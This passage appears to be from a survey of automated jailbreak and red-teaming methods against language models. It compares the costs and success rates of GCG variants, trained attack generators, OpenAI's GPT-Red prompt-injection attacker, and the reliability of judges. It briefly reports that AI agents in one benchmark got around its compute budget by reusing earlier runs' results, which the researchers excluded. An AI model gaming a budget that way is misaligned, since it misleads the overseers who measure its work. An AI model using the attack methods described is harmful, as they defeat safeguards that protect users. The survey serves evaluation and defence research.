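In measured time, PDPS took 29% as long as full sampling for 512 tokens on Qwen3 14B, and about 8% as long for 4,096. On Llama 2 13B, it took between 10% and 17% as long. Across four models and four sets of requests, its success rate was always at least 97% of that of full sampling. Completing 64 replies with PDPS gave an average success rate of 96%, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples.

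Hajra and colleagues also compared sampling with prompt search on Qwen2.5 7B. GCG succeeded on 48% of AdvBench requests when the model gave one reply to each optimised prompt. Sampling 16 ordinary replies to the unchanged request succeeded on 49%, and sampling 16 replies with PDPS succeeded on 71%. These rates are not directly comparable, because GCG had one chance per request and the other methods had 16. GCG's rate also rose when the researchers sampled more replies to its prompts.

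More replies also give a judge more chances to be wrong. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one of 64 such replies about 47% of the time, if its errors are independent.

Sampling works poorly when the unwanted reply is extremely rare. On Qwen3 32B, 1,024 replies per request gave only 56% success, and PDPS gave 43%. With a small fixed addition to each request, PDPS reached 100% and 64 ordinary samples reached 99%. A single reply to each altered request gave 64%, so the near-perfect rates needed both the addition and many samples. Selecting varied replies added almost nothing here, because ordinary samples already succeeded on nearly every request.

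### Why the speed-ups don't multiply

The table collects the developers' own figures. Where they gave numbers of steps or minutes, the speed-up is the ratio.

| Method | Main saving | Speed-up | Compared with | Measure and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Steps | 1.02 | GCG | Steps, Vicuna 7B |
| MAGIC | Steps | Up to 1.5 | GCG | Time, Llama 2 7B |
| TAO-Attack | Steps | 2.0 | I-GCG | Steps, Llama 2 7B |
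| SlotGCG | Steps | 3.4 | GCG | Steps in successful searches, Llama 2 7B |
| ACG | Steps and candidates | 38 | GCG | Announced overall speed-up |
| BEAST | Candidates | More than 60 | Gradient-based attack | Time, Vicuna 7B |
| PGD | Candidates | Up to 10 | Attacks on discrete tokens | Time to the same result |
| BOSS | Unclear | 2.4 | GCG | Time for one suffix on 20 requests, Llama 2 7B |
| PDPS | Length of most replies | 3.4 to 12 | 1,024 full replies | Sampling time, Qwen3 14B |

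Multiplying the speedup factors for MAGIC, TAO-Attack, SlotGCG, ACG, PGD and BOSS gives about 9,300. At that speedup, the 77-minute GCG run that Zhao and colleagues timed would take half a second, less than a tenth of the time a single GCG step takes.

Some of these methods save the same work. MAGIC and ACG both swap several tokens at once, so each helps less when the other is already in use. Others can't usefully be combined. PGD, for example, replaces the scoring of candidates with gradient steps, so a smaller set of candidates wouldn't speed it up. The reported speedups also have different baselines. TAO-Attack's factor of 2.0 is relative to I-GCG, which already includes improvements on GCG, and PDPS doesn't speed up a prompt search at all.

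In tests, multiplying the speed-ups of two methods has both underestimated and overestimated the speed-up from combining them. On Llama 2 7B, Jeong and colleagues found that GCG needed 138 steps to succeed and I-GCG needed 123, a speed-up of 1.1. Multiplying this by SlotGCG's speed-up of 3.4 predicts 36 steps for I-GCG and SlotGCG together, but the combination needed only 19. GCG-Hij, a variant that increases the attention on the altered tokens, needed 78 steps alone. The same calculation predicts 23 steps for GCG-Hij with SlotGCG's positions, but the measured average was 35.

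## Spreading the cost over many requests and models

Most of the searches described so far start from scratch for each request. An evaluator with hundreds of requests can instead do most of the computation once, to produce something reusable such as a prompt or a trained model, and then use little compute on each request. This is called amortisation, after the accounting practice of spreading the cost of a purchase over the years of its use.

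Let F be the cost of making the reusable part, a the cost of a separate search for one request, and b the cost per request once the reusable part exists. Reuse breaks even after

n = F / (a − b)

requests. Suppose that training a model to write attacks takes 300 GPU hours, a separate search takes 1.3 hours, and the trained model needs 0.05 hours per request. The break-even point is 300/1.25 = 240 requests. For 100 requests, separate searches are cheaper (130 hours against 305), and for 1,000 the trained model is (350 hours against 1,300). If the developer patches the target after 200 requests and the trained model stops working, the training never pays for itself.

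The formula assumes that both approaches succeed equally often. Where they don't, the costs to compare are those per success.

### One prompt for many requests

The simplest thing to reuse is a universal prompt, which the search optimises over several requests at once. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) compared a universal prompt with separate GCG searches and a trained generator. The table shows the results for 100 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat.

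| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Success | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GCG searches, best suffix | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| Separate GCG searches, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| Universal search, best suffix | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| Universal search, all saved suffixes | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| Trained generator | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

The universal search took as long as five separate searches, so it saves time when there are more than about five requests. It was probably this fast because GCG can start with one request and add others as the suffix begins to work, so the early steps take less compute.

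The table exaggerates the difference in success. Liao and Sun picked 56 of the 100 requests from those on which separate searches had already failed, even when every candidate was tried. On 30 requests chosen at random, the best suffix from a separate search succeeded 20% of the time, and the best universal suffix succeeded 23% of the time.

Trying all 257 saved suffixes on every request requires 25,700 replies from the target, but the reported time is still six hours, so the table apparently leaves out testing time.

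A universal prompt can't adapt to the request it follows. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) calls this the major inherent drawback of universal prompts and uses it to argue for training a generator.

### Starting from an earlier result

A warm start keeps the separate searches but begins each one from a suffix that worked elsewhere. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, noticed that GCG's loss falls much faster on some kinds of request than on others. They therefore found a suffix for an easy request first and started the harder searches from it. (Their full method is I-GCG, the baseline for TAO-Attack.)

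On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, the warm start alone cut the average number of steps from 510 to 64 and raised success from 54% to 68%. This eightfold reduction doesn't count the search for the first suffix. In a test on one request, plain GCG took about 2,000 steps to converge, and a version that swaps several tokens at once took about 400. Spread over 50 requests, a 2,000-step first search adds 40 steps to each and lowers the speed-up to a factor of 4.9, while a 400-step search adds 8 and lowers it to 7.1. For a single hard request, the first search could take more steps than the warm start saves.

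*Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeGCG, which makes the starting suffix more general. It first minimises the loss on only the first token of the reply, which is the same agreeable word for every request, then continues from the resulting suffix with the full target reply. Splitting the search helps because the first token is the hardest part of the reply to optimise. On Llama 2, DeGCG brought the first token's loss close to zero within 100 steps, while GCG's was still above 10.

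DeGCG's accounting is unusually complete, since both stages together had the same 500 steps as GCG. With one suffix for many requests, success on 159 new requests to Llama 2 rose from 19.5% to 39.0%. (The abstract credits this figure to a variant that alternates between the stages, but the results table gives it for the two-stage version.)

The first stage can also run on a different open model from the second. When it ran on Mistral, success on Llama 2 was 28.9%, still better than GCG from scratch. The choice of starting suffix matters a lot. When Liu, Xie and colleagues started from an ordinary GCG suffix found on Starling, success on Llama 2 was only 12.6%, worse than with no warm start. With a first-token suffix from Starling, it was 29.6%.

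### Training a model to write the prompts

A trained generator can write suffixes for new requests without running a search for each one. To build AmpleGCG, Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 requests, kept all the candidate suffixes and filtered out those that failed. They then trained a copy of Llama 2 7B to write a suffix for a given request, using the 318 requests that had working suffixes on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. According to the follow-up *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), the training data held 200 successful suffixes per request, or about 63,600 examples.

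The trained generator writes 200 suffixes in about four seconds. The six minutes in the table therefore cover only writing the suffixes, not the training or the target's replies. At 1.22 hours each, the 445 searches would have taken about 540 hours on Llama 2 alone. Filtering may have taken as long again, because the target had to reply to every candidate.

The training data came from 445 searches and the trained generator uses almost no compute, so it starts to save compute after roughly 445 requests, before counting the filter. AdvBench has only 520 requests. The generator makes most sense for someone with many more requests to test, or for someone who downloads it after Liao and Sun have trained it.

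Jia and colleagues list much lower success rates for AmpleGCG, 28% on Llama 2 and 66% on Vicuna. The number of suffixes per request may explain part of the difference. In the original test, success on Llama 2 was 83% with 50 suffixes instead of 200. Jia and colleagues also checked the apparent successes by hand.

AdvPrompter trains a generator to write readable suffixes, without needing a collection of completed searches. Training alternates between searching for suffixes and teaching the generator to produce them. The search takes candidate tokens from the generator's own predictions and keeps those that lower the loss, so its candidates get better as the generator improves. Training needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

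Paulus and colleagues report that AdvPrompter is about 800 times faster than earlier methods. It writes a suffix in one to two seconds, while earlier methods take 20 minutes to several hours. The speedup excludes training time. If the alternative is a 20-minute search, it takes about 30 requests to save the time spent on every ten hours of training. Success rates also matter, and Jia and colleagues reprint AdvPrompter results of 64% on Vicuna and 24% on Llama 2.

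A generator that handles only the kinds of request it was trained on has to be retrained whenever the evaluator's goals change. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) propose a pipeline for training attackers that can pursue goals they never trained on.

### Learning which ingredients to combine

The reusable part can be much smaller than a language model. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picks requests and tactics at random and prompts a language model to write an attack from them. Adaptive Instruction Composition instead learns which combinations are worth trying.

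It treats the choice as a bandit problem, as in prompt selection. In each trial, a network with only 2,201 weights predicts a success score and an uncertainty for each of 500 random combinations. The program draws a random score from each prediction, tries the combination with the highest draw, and updates the network with a judge's verdict on the target's reply. If one combination has a predicted score of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the second still gets the higher draw about 31% of the time. The program therefore keeps testing combinations whose scores are uncertain.

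Over 10,000 trials, the success rate on Llama 3 70B was 8.8% with random combination and 45.0% with the version that favours known successes. On Mistral 7B it rose from 25.2% to 56.7%. These figures include the trials in which the network was still learning. Each run took 70 to 120 GPU hours, about the same elapsed time as with random combination. On Llama 3 70B, that is about one and a half minutes of GPU time per success, compared with roughly seven for random combination.

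The HarmBench results are harder to interpret. Adaptive Instruction Composition succeeded on 100% of requests to Mistral 7B and 93.4% to Llama 3 70B, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2%. But its network had trained for 10,000 trials before the test, it could make up to 150 attempts per request, and the competing methods' scores came from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* makes the same points.

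That comparison omits random combination, which might have done well. If every request had the average 8.8% chance per attempt, 150 random attempts would almost certainly include a success. Real requests vary in difficulty and HarmBench uses a different judge, so the true rate would be lower. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 93.4% came from training and how much from the 150 attempts.

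### Searching on one model to attack another

Transfer between models also saves money because an evaluator can search on an open model and pay only to test the finished prompts on a closed one, as in the AutoDAN experiments.

Success usually falls when suffixes found on one model are used on another. Jia and colleagues searched for suffixes on Vicuna 7B and succeeded on every request there, but the same suffixes worked on only 22% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. Plain GCG's suffixes reached 10% on GPT-3.5 and 0% on GPT-4. But AmpleGCG, trained only on open models, reached 99% on one version of GPT-3.5 and 90% on an earlier one.

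AmpleGCG's advantage comes partly from generating suffixes fast enough to allow many attempts. If each suffix had an independent 4% chance of transferring, a success would take 25 suffixes on average. Finding that many would take about 30 hours at 1.22 hours per search, while AmpleGCG generates them in half a second. However, attempts on the same request are rarely independent, and every suffix may fail on some requests.

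Transfer is also hard to predict. Liu, Xie and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models trained on human preferences resisted transferred suffixes. A failed transfer is weak evidence that a closed model is safe, because a search run directly on that model might have succeeded.

Learned policies can also transfer between models. Zymet and colleagues trained their network against Mistral 7B and used it unchanged on Llama 3 70B, where it succeeded in 25.4% of trials. That is nearly three times the rate for random combination, but well below the 45.0% for a network trained on Llama 3 itself. A network trained on Llama 3 and used on Mistral succeeded in 55.5% of trials, compared with 56.7% for one trained on Mistral.

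### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker trained on a much larger scale. It mainly attempts prompt injection, placing instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker from GPT-5.5 by self-play, in which it and several defending models learn at the same time. The attacker can edit one designated piece of text, test drafts on the defender and revise them. It earns a reward if its final version works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.

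Training GPT-Red used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. This comparison doesn't include hours or FLOPs, so outsiders can't calculate a break-even point. OpenAI spreads this compute over two uses by having GPT-Red test models and generate training examples for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), says that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of this gap comes from repeated tries. GPT-5.5 without the special training roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could query the target.

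OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. On a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, its failure rate was just under 23%, compared with more than 90% for GPT-5, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*. Both figures measure resistance to the attacker that helped train the model. After correcting one grading error, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a harder test, a set written by people in the competition.

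Outsiders can check little of this, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and ran the competition scenarios on its own copy, but they can attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods. Some outside evidence also suggests that GPT-Red finds real weaknesses. It met all three of its goals against a working vending-machine agent built by another company, Andon Labs. A research team also independently found a very similar version of one of GPT-Red's main attacks, though OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first.

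GPT-Red had less training on long conversations, images and ordinary jailbreaks, so its results are weaker evidence about the jailbreak searches compared here. It will also become less useful as targets improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* predicts attack success from the capability gap between attacker and target, and suggests that an attacker of fixed ability may stop working on future models. The attacker then has to be trained again.

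### Attackers that repeat themselves

The main objection to trained attackers is that they repeat failures they have already found, because the reward favors whichever attack works most often. Suppose an attacker earns a point whenever the target greets it in French, and one wording works 90% of the time and another 60%. Always using the first earns 0.90 points per attempt on average, and alternating earns 0.75, so training removes the second wording even though it reveals a different weakness. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* reports that attackers trained by reinforcement learning converge on a single output.

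The same work proposes withholding the reward for prompts already found. In the example, the first wording would then earn nothing and the second would earn 0.60. But if the rule blocks only exact repeats, the attacker could earn the reward again by trivially rewording a prompt. A second technique trains two attackers together and rewards them for differing from each other.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates generating goals from training an attacker to achieve them. The first step automatically generates a varied list of goals. The attacker is then trained to achieve each one, according to a related OpenAI article, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. This prevents the attacker from pursuing only the easiest goal, although it could still use the same trick for all of them.

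Attacks are easy to vary if they don't have to work, so a fair comparison of variety holds the success rate constant. *DiveR-CT* tests its own diversity reward this way and reports more varied attacks than its baselines at several success rates.

Zymet and colleagues' results on Llama 3 70B show how much variety a higher success rate can cost.

| How the program chose | Successful attacks | Different requests among them |
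|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 |
| Learned, favouring exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Learned, favouring known successes | 4,500 | 1,052 |

The last version had almost three times as many successes as the exploring version but covered 20% fewer requests. It used the most tactics of the three, 2,933, so it narrowed only in subject matter. An evaluator who needs training examples for known weaknesses may prefer it, but one looking for unknown weaknesses should prefer the exploring version.

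Liao and Sun found AmpleGCG's suffixes more varied than GCG's, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one suffix into another. This measure doesn't show whether the suffixes exploit different weaknesses, since two strings of gibberish can differ in every character and still exploit the same one.

GPT-Red's developers found in early experiments that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They therefore trained against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks found against one often failed on the others. The attacker had therefore learned to adapt to its target, but it could still use only a few kinds of attack on each.

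## Whether the speed-ups hold under equal budgets and stricter scoring

Being k times faster per step than GCG does not by itself show that a method finds as many failures in 1/k of the time, or that a red team using it will learn more about a model's safety. Each faster step may achieve less, the judge may wrongly count some attempts as successes, and a search that finds one kind of failure faster may still miss all the others.

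### Thirty-three methods with the same compute

*Claudini* provides the best evidence on the first conclusion, with an equal-budget test of 33 published methods. Each search got 10¹⁷ FLOPs to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten random tokens. The prompt contained no request, and the random targets had no meaning for a method to exploit.

A budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs is close to that of an ordinary GCG run. On Llama 2 7B, a forward pass over 25 tokens takes about 0.33 trillion FLOPs and a GCG step takes the equivalent of 515 passes, so the budget allows about 600 steps. Probe sampling needs only about 80 passes per step, so it can take more than six times as many steps.

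The paper's formula sums the loss over the ten target tokens, but the published values must be per-token averages. A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8 per token, or 118 in total, and even the worst method averaged only about 18. GCG's mean loss of 4.43 therefore means a target token typically had a probability of about 1.2%.

The table sets these losses beside the speed-ups that the methods' developers report, which have different baselines and units.

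| Method | Reported speed-up | Mean loss at equal compute | Models (of 5) on which it beat GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | 2.0 | 3.26 | 5 |
| MAC | 1.02 | 3.85 | 4 |
| Probe sampling | 3.5 | 4.10 | 4 |
| GCG | – | 4.43 | – |
| PGD | Up to 10 | 4.44 | 2 |
| MAGIC | Up to 1.5 | 5.18 | 1 |
| ACG | 38 | 6.43 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | – | 9.24 | 0 |
| Faster-GCG | – | 10.83 | 0 |
| SlotGCG | 3.4 | 11.24 | 0 |
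| BEAST | More than 60 | 13.58 | 0 |

The reported speed-ups predict the losses poorly. MAC's developers found almost no saving on single requests, yet MAC beat GCG on four of the five models. ACG, reported to be 38 times faster, did worse than GCG on all five. Only seven entries in the full results beat GCG, and two of those are versions of the same method.

*Claudini* uses the name "I-GCG" for that method, which Li, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which changes how gradients pass back through the model's layers. The baseline for TAO-Attack is a different method, by Jia and colleagues, that is also called I-GCG. *Claudini* lists it as "MC-GCG", and it averaged 3.88.

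BEAST may rank low because it takes its candidate tokens from the model's own predictions, and a natural-sounding prompt is unlikely to lead to ten random tokens. It is also designed to stop early, so the program used up the budget by repeating the whole beam search and keeping the best suffix, which helps much less than improving one suffix over hundreds of steps.

### What a gap in loss is worth

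The test measured the loss each method reached with a fixed budget, not how quickly it got there. Probe sampling's final loss was only 0.33 lower than GCG's, but it may still have reached GCG's final loss several times faster than GCG did.

If GCG's loss falls by 0.15 each time its compute doubles, a gap of 0.33 equals 0.33/0.15 = 2.2 doublings, so GCG would need 2^2.2 ≈ 4.6 times as much compute to catch up. If its loss falls by 1.0 per doubling, it would need only 2^0.33 ≈ 1.26 times as much. Losses at a single budget can't show which case is closer, so a comparison would also have to report the compute each method needed to reach a given loss.

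The gap could also be partly chance. On most models, the standard deviation across targets was 1 to 3 for both methods, and probe sampling did slightly worse than GCG on Gemma 2 2B. The results are good evidence that probe sampling doesn't waste its extra steps, but they don't confirm any particular speed-up.

ACG, Faster-GCG and BEAST are easier to judge. If a method's loss is well above GCG's after both have used the same compute, it was slower on this task over the whole budget, regardless of how much compute each step used.

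### Tuning GCG helps more than probe sampling

All the losses so far come from runs with default settings, such as GCG's 512 candidates per step. *Claudini* also tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen 2.5 7B. Probe sampling was left out because tuning it would have meant trying different draft models too.

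Tuning GCG's settings, without changing the algorithm, lowered its mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26. That drop is more than three times the difference between GCG and probe sampling.

Tuning also changed the ranking of the methods. With default settings, TAO-Attack and AttnGCG (a GCG variant that also steers the model's attention) both beat GCG. After tuning, GCG beat both (3.26, compared with 3.46 and 3.68). Researchers who tune their own method but leave GCG at its defaults can therefore report an improvement that GCG would have matched if they had tuned it too. *Claudini* urges developers of new attacks to tune the baselines as well.

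AutoPrompt ranked about twentieth with default settings, so it was presumably among the 25 methods tuned. It wasn't among the 12 best tuned configurations, the only ones tested further. This is some evidence that poor settings alone don't explain AutoPrompt's weakness, a question the original comparison with GCG left open.

Settings tuned on one model may not suit another. Tuning lowered the loss of ADC, the method that starts from mixtures of tokens, from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen, but raised it from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2. Its average loss over the five models rose from 4.47 to 6.03. The equal budget also leaves out the tuning trials, which took at least 100 searches per method.

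The best algorithms written by AI agents reached a mean loss of 1.85, or a typical probability of 16% per target token. Most of them recombine parts of published methods and change the settings. The agent-written algorithms' advantage comes entirely from four of the five models. On Llama 2 7B, the two best had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, about the same as plain GCG's 4.15, and tuned GCG did better than both with 3.05. Even at equal compute, how much better one method is than another depends on the model.

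The agents also found ways around the compute budget. One started each new run from the best suffix of the previous run, so it benefited from earlier compute that wasn't counted toward the new run. The researchers excluded such results.

### What random tokens leave out

To compare the search procedures alone, *Claudini* removed or changed parts that some methods depend on. It removed TAO-Attack's penalty for refusals, which had saved most of its steps in its developers' own tests. TAO-Attack still came second, so its ranking of tokens by direction may help more than those tests suggested. SlotGCG normally spreads its tokens through the request, but *Claudini* gave it no request, so half of its 15 tokens became fixed random filler that it could not adjust.

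The paper warns that a method's poor rank here may come from the new implementation rather than from a weak attack. The Faster-GCG paper reported lower losses than GCG at a fixed budget, but here Faster-GCG trails GCG by 6.4 points, a gap so large that an unsuitable default setting could be the cause.

The test compares AutoPrompt with GCG but leaves out AutoDAN and APE, so it provides no evidence about either. The sentences AutoDAN takes from a human-written jailbreak have no obvious use in producing random tokens, and the model that proposes prompts in APE would have no task to infer.

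Achieving low loss on random tokens is not the same as jailbreaking a model, but the agent-designed methods also did better than the published ones in separate tests on safety-trained models.

### Refusal phrases and trained judges

Many of the success rates reported alongside speed-ups, including those for probe sampling and MAC, come from checking replies against a list of refusal phrases. To measure how often such a list agrees with people, Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on about 600 replies, half of which their own judge had marked as successful attacks.

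| Judge | Agreement with people | Correct on harmless, unrelated paragraphs | Correct on replies that refuse and then comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 70% | 28% | 45% |
| GPT-4 with a published prompt | 88% | 100% | 89% |
| HarmBench's trained judge | 93% | 98% | 96% |

Agreeing with people 70% of the time is not much, since guessing would agree about half the time. The phrase list counted 72% of the harmless paragraphs as successful attacks because they contained no refusal. It also missed more than half of the replies that opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. The trained judge is Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on GPT-4's verdicts.

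A weak judge can undermine the claim that a faster method succeeds as often as a slower one. Suppose GCG truly succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and a faster method on 40. If the phrase list wrongly accepts 20% of GCG's failures and 35% of the faster method's, the measured totals are 60 successes for GCG and 61 for the faster method. The error rates could differ in this way if the faster method more often makes the model produce nonsense. A weak judge affects measured running times only if the search stops when the judge accepts a response.

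Judge errors also add up over many attempts, as they do when an evaluator samples many replies. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tried 727 prompts for each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if two judges agreed that any single prompt had worked. If each judge wrongly flagged 1% of replies and their mistakes were independent, one judge alone would report a false success for nearly every request, while the two would agree on one for about 7% of requests. In practice, two language models are likely to share some mistakes.

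A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how much harmful content a reply contains. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, scores each reply from 0 to 1. In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge and found that their results differed on Gemma 3 12B. This model often went along with a harmful request without giving any useful detail. HarmBench's judge tends to count such a reply as a success, while StrongREJECT gives it a low score.

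### AutoPrompt, GCG and AutoDAN under one judge

In 2024, HarmBench tested AutoPrompt, GCG and AutoDAN on the same 400 requests with the same judging method. The models are now old, but the results allow a comparison of the three attacks that the original papers do not. The last row covers the 19 models on which all three attacks ran.

| Target model | Direct request | AutoPrompt | GCG | AutoDAN |
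|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 15.3% | 32.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8% | 20.5% | 37.5% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.3% | 56.3% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 39.0% | 34.8% | 46.0% | 71.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8% | 60.5% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Average of 19 models | 29.4% | 43.7% | 54.3% | 52.3% |

GCG beat AutoPrompt on 18 of the 19 models and tied on the other. The version of AutoPrompt tested included improvements from GCG, so the gap is unlikely to come from an outdated baseline.

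Under the stricter judging, success rates fell but the gap between GCG and AutoPrompt widened. In the original comparison on Llama 2 7B, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% of single requests and GCG on 56%. On the 200 HarmBench requests most like those, AutoPrompt succeeded on 17% and GCG on 34.5%. On Vicuna 7B, the gap grew from 4 to 14.5 percentage points. The requests also changed between the two tests, so the stricter judging may not explain all of the difference.

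Neither GCG nor AutoDAN is better overall. AutoDAN had the higher success rate on ten models and GCG on nine. AutoDAN did best on models that already complied often with direct requests, and it added nothing on the Llama 2 models. A claim that AutoDAN saves time compared with GCG therefore means little unless it names the target model, because on some models AutoDAN succeeds too rarely to give a meaningful time per success.

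A quarter of the requests are for copyrighted text, and an attack on one of these succeeds only if the model reproduces the text. Small models rarely can, so most success rates stay below about 75%. The test also didn't give the three methods equal compute. Mazeika and colleagues report that one GCG search takes about 20 minutes on a model with seven billion parameters, and they replaced GPT-4 with a cheaper open model for the rewriting in AutoDAN.

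On Orca 2 and Zephyr, AutoPrompt did slightly worse than asking directly. Its suffixes presumably made the chosen opening more likely, as they were optimized to do, but this didn't lead to more harmful replies.

### Scoring the reply instead of its opening

Wu and colleagues tested how much the target loss limits a search. Their attack, ECHO, rewords a request step by step and keeps the versions that score best. They ran it on 100 requests to Llama 2 7B with four different scores, leaving the rest of the program unchanged.

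| What the search scores | Mean StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random numbers) | 0.06 | 1% | 74 |
| Words shared by request and reply | 0.10 | 2% | 74 |
| Probability of an agreeable opening | 0.25 | 8% | 82 |
| Harmfulness of the whole reply | 0.79 | 59% | 82 |

The last score comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the ratings of three larger models. Using this score instead of the probability of an opening raised the success rate from 8% to 59% in the same running time. None of the speed-ups in the earlier sections changes the success rate that much, and most only make it faster to minimise the loss on an opening.

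The test favours ECHO in several ways. Wu and colleagues had used the harmfulness score to choose how often the search makes each kind of edit, so the program was already tuned to it. For the comparison, they used a generic target opening, whereas GCG's target also restates the request to keep the reply on topic. A program built for the comparison score, which is faster to compute, could also have tested many more candidates in 82 seconds.

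The search might also have learned to score well with the judges without producing harmful replies, since the small model and the final judges were trained on similar ratings. A human check makes this less likely. Two people who couldn't see any automatic scores rated 200 of ECHO's replies from two other models. They counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successes, close to the 71% from HarmBench's judge.

ECHO's highest published success rates need more careful interpretation because they are based on the best of 25 prompts per request, while the competing attacks get one. On Llama 3.1 8B, ECHO succeeded on 80% of requests with 25 prompts and 66% with one.

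### Why a failed search proves little

An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the search finds, within its budget, a prompt that gets the model to comply. If the judge has no false positives, this rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, which is the share of requests for which any such prompt exists. A larger budget can raise the bound, provided that the evaluator counts every success found during the search. GCG normally tests only its final suffix, though an earlier one may have worked, so Beyer and colleagues also tried all the intermediate prompts, which can only make an attack stronger.

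The random-token test has a harmless example of how far below V a search can stop. GCG's average loss on Qwen 2.5 7B was 7.62. The prompt had room for 15 tokens and the target had only ten, so an agent running GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting prompt, which brought the loss down to 0.04. *Claudini* excluded this result because it isn't a new search algorithm, but it shows that GCG's loss was high because GCG didn't find the nearly perfect prompts within its budget, and not because the model strongly resisted producing those tokens.

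In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B to withstand GCG by running GCG against it throughout training. On 200 requests, GCG then succeeded on none, AutoDAN on 10.5%, and TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the attacks, on 76.5%. A tenfold speed-up would have let an evaluator confirm GCG's failure sooner, or run ten times as many steps in the same time, but it would not have revealed the weakness that TAP found.

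Adding compute to the same search also tends to bring diminishing returns. Suppose that GCG breaks 60 of 100 requests within 100 steps, 75 within 500 and 80 within 2,500. A fivefold speed-up lets the evaluator find the same 75 failures with a fifth of the compute, or five more with the same compute. If a different attack would break 15 of the remaining 25, the evaluator learns more by using the saved compute to run that attack.

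### The same searches on newer models

Recent results for GCG and AutoDAN come mostly from developers of competing attacks. As in HarmBench, the better method depends on the target model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 30% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.6% for AutoDAN. AutoDAN did better on Qwen 2.5 7B (52% against 46%) and Gemma 3 12B (16% against 0.8%).

These low rates don't show that the newer models are safe. ECHO succeeded on 53% of requests to Gemma 3 12B using one prompt per request, and a hand-designed attack that needs no search reached 65%. GCG's near-zero result on that model therefore reflects GCG's weakness more than the model's safety.

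*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap. Its method regularly samples replies from the model and picks a promising one as the next target, instead of fixing the target in advance. It also uses a longer suffix when progress stalls. The paper reports success on all 100 AdvBench requests to each of 40 open models, which have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On four of those models, the strongest earlier gradient attacks averaged a 53.2% success rate.

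By default, the method updates its suffix in the style of COLD-Attack, which had the highest loss of any method in the random-token test. If the results hold up, the choice of target matters more than how efficiently the program minimises the loss on that target.

The 100% figure needs independent confirmation. Xiu and colleagues count a success when a reply passes a threshold on their own scorer, which rates harmfulness, relevance and similar qualities. They also use a scorer that rates the same qualities to choose targets during the search. They judged the earlier attacks in the same way, but only their own method had been steered towards high scores. Mazeika and colleagues warn that such steering can inflate results, and provide a second judge for the search so that the final judge stays separate.

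The evidence on closed models is more limited because GCG and AutoDAN can't search on them directly. Wu and colleagues tried ECHO prompts from open models on GPT-5.4, using 25 per request, and succeeded on 10% of requests. As with other transferred prompts, this rate is only a weak lower bound on how often attacks could succeed.

### A substitute that takes one second

Beyer and colleagues tested whether evaluators who only want to know which of several models is the most robust need a search at all. They attacked 33 open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters, using six methods that included GCG, AutoDAN and BEAST. Running all six took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 processor, while sending the requests without any attack took about one second each.

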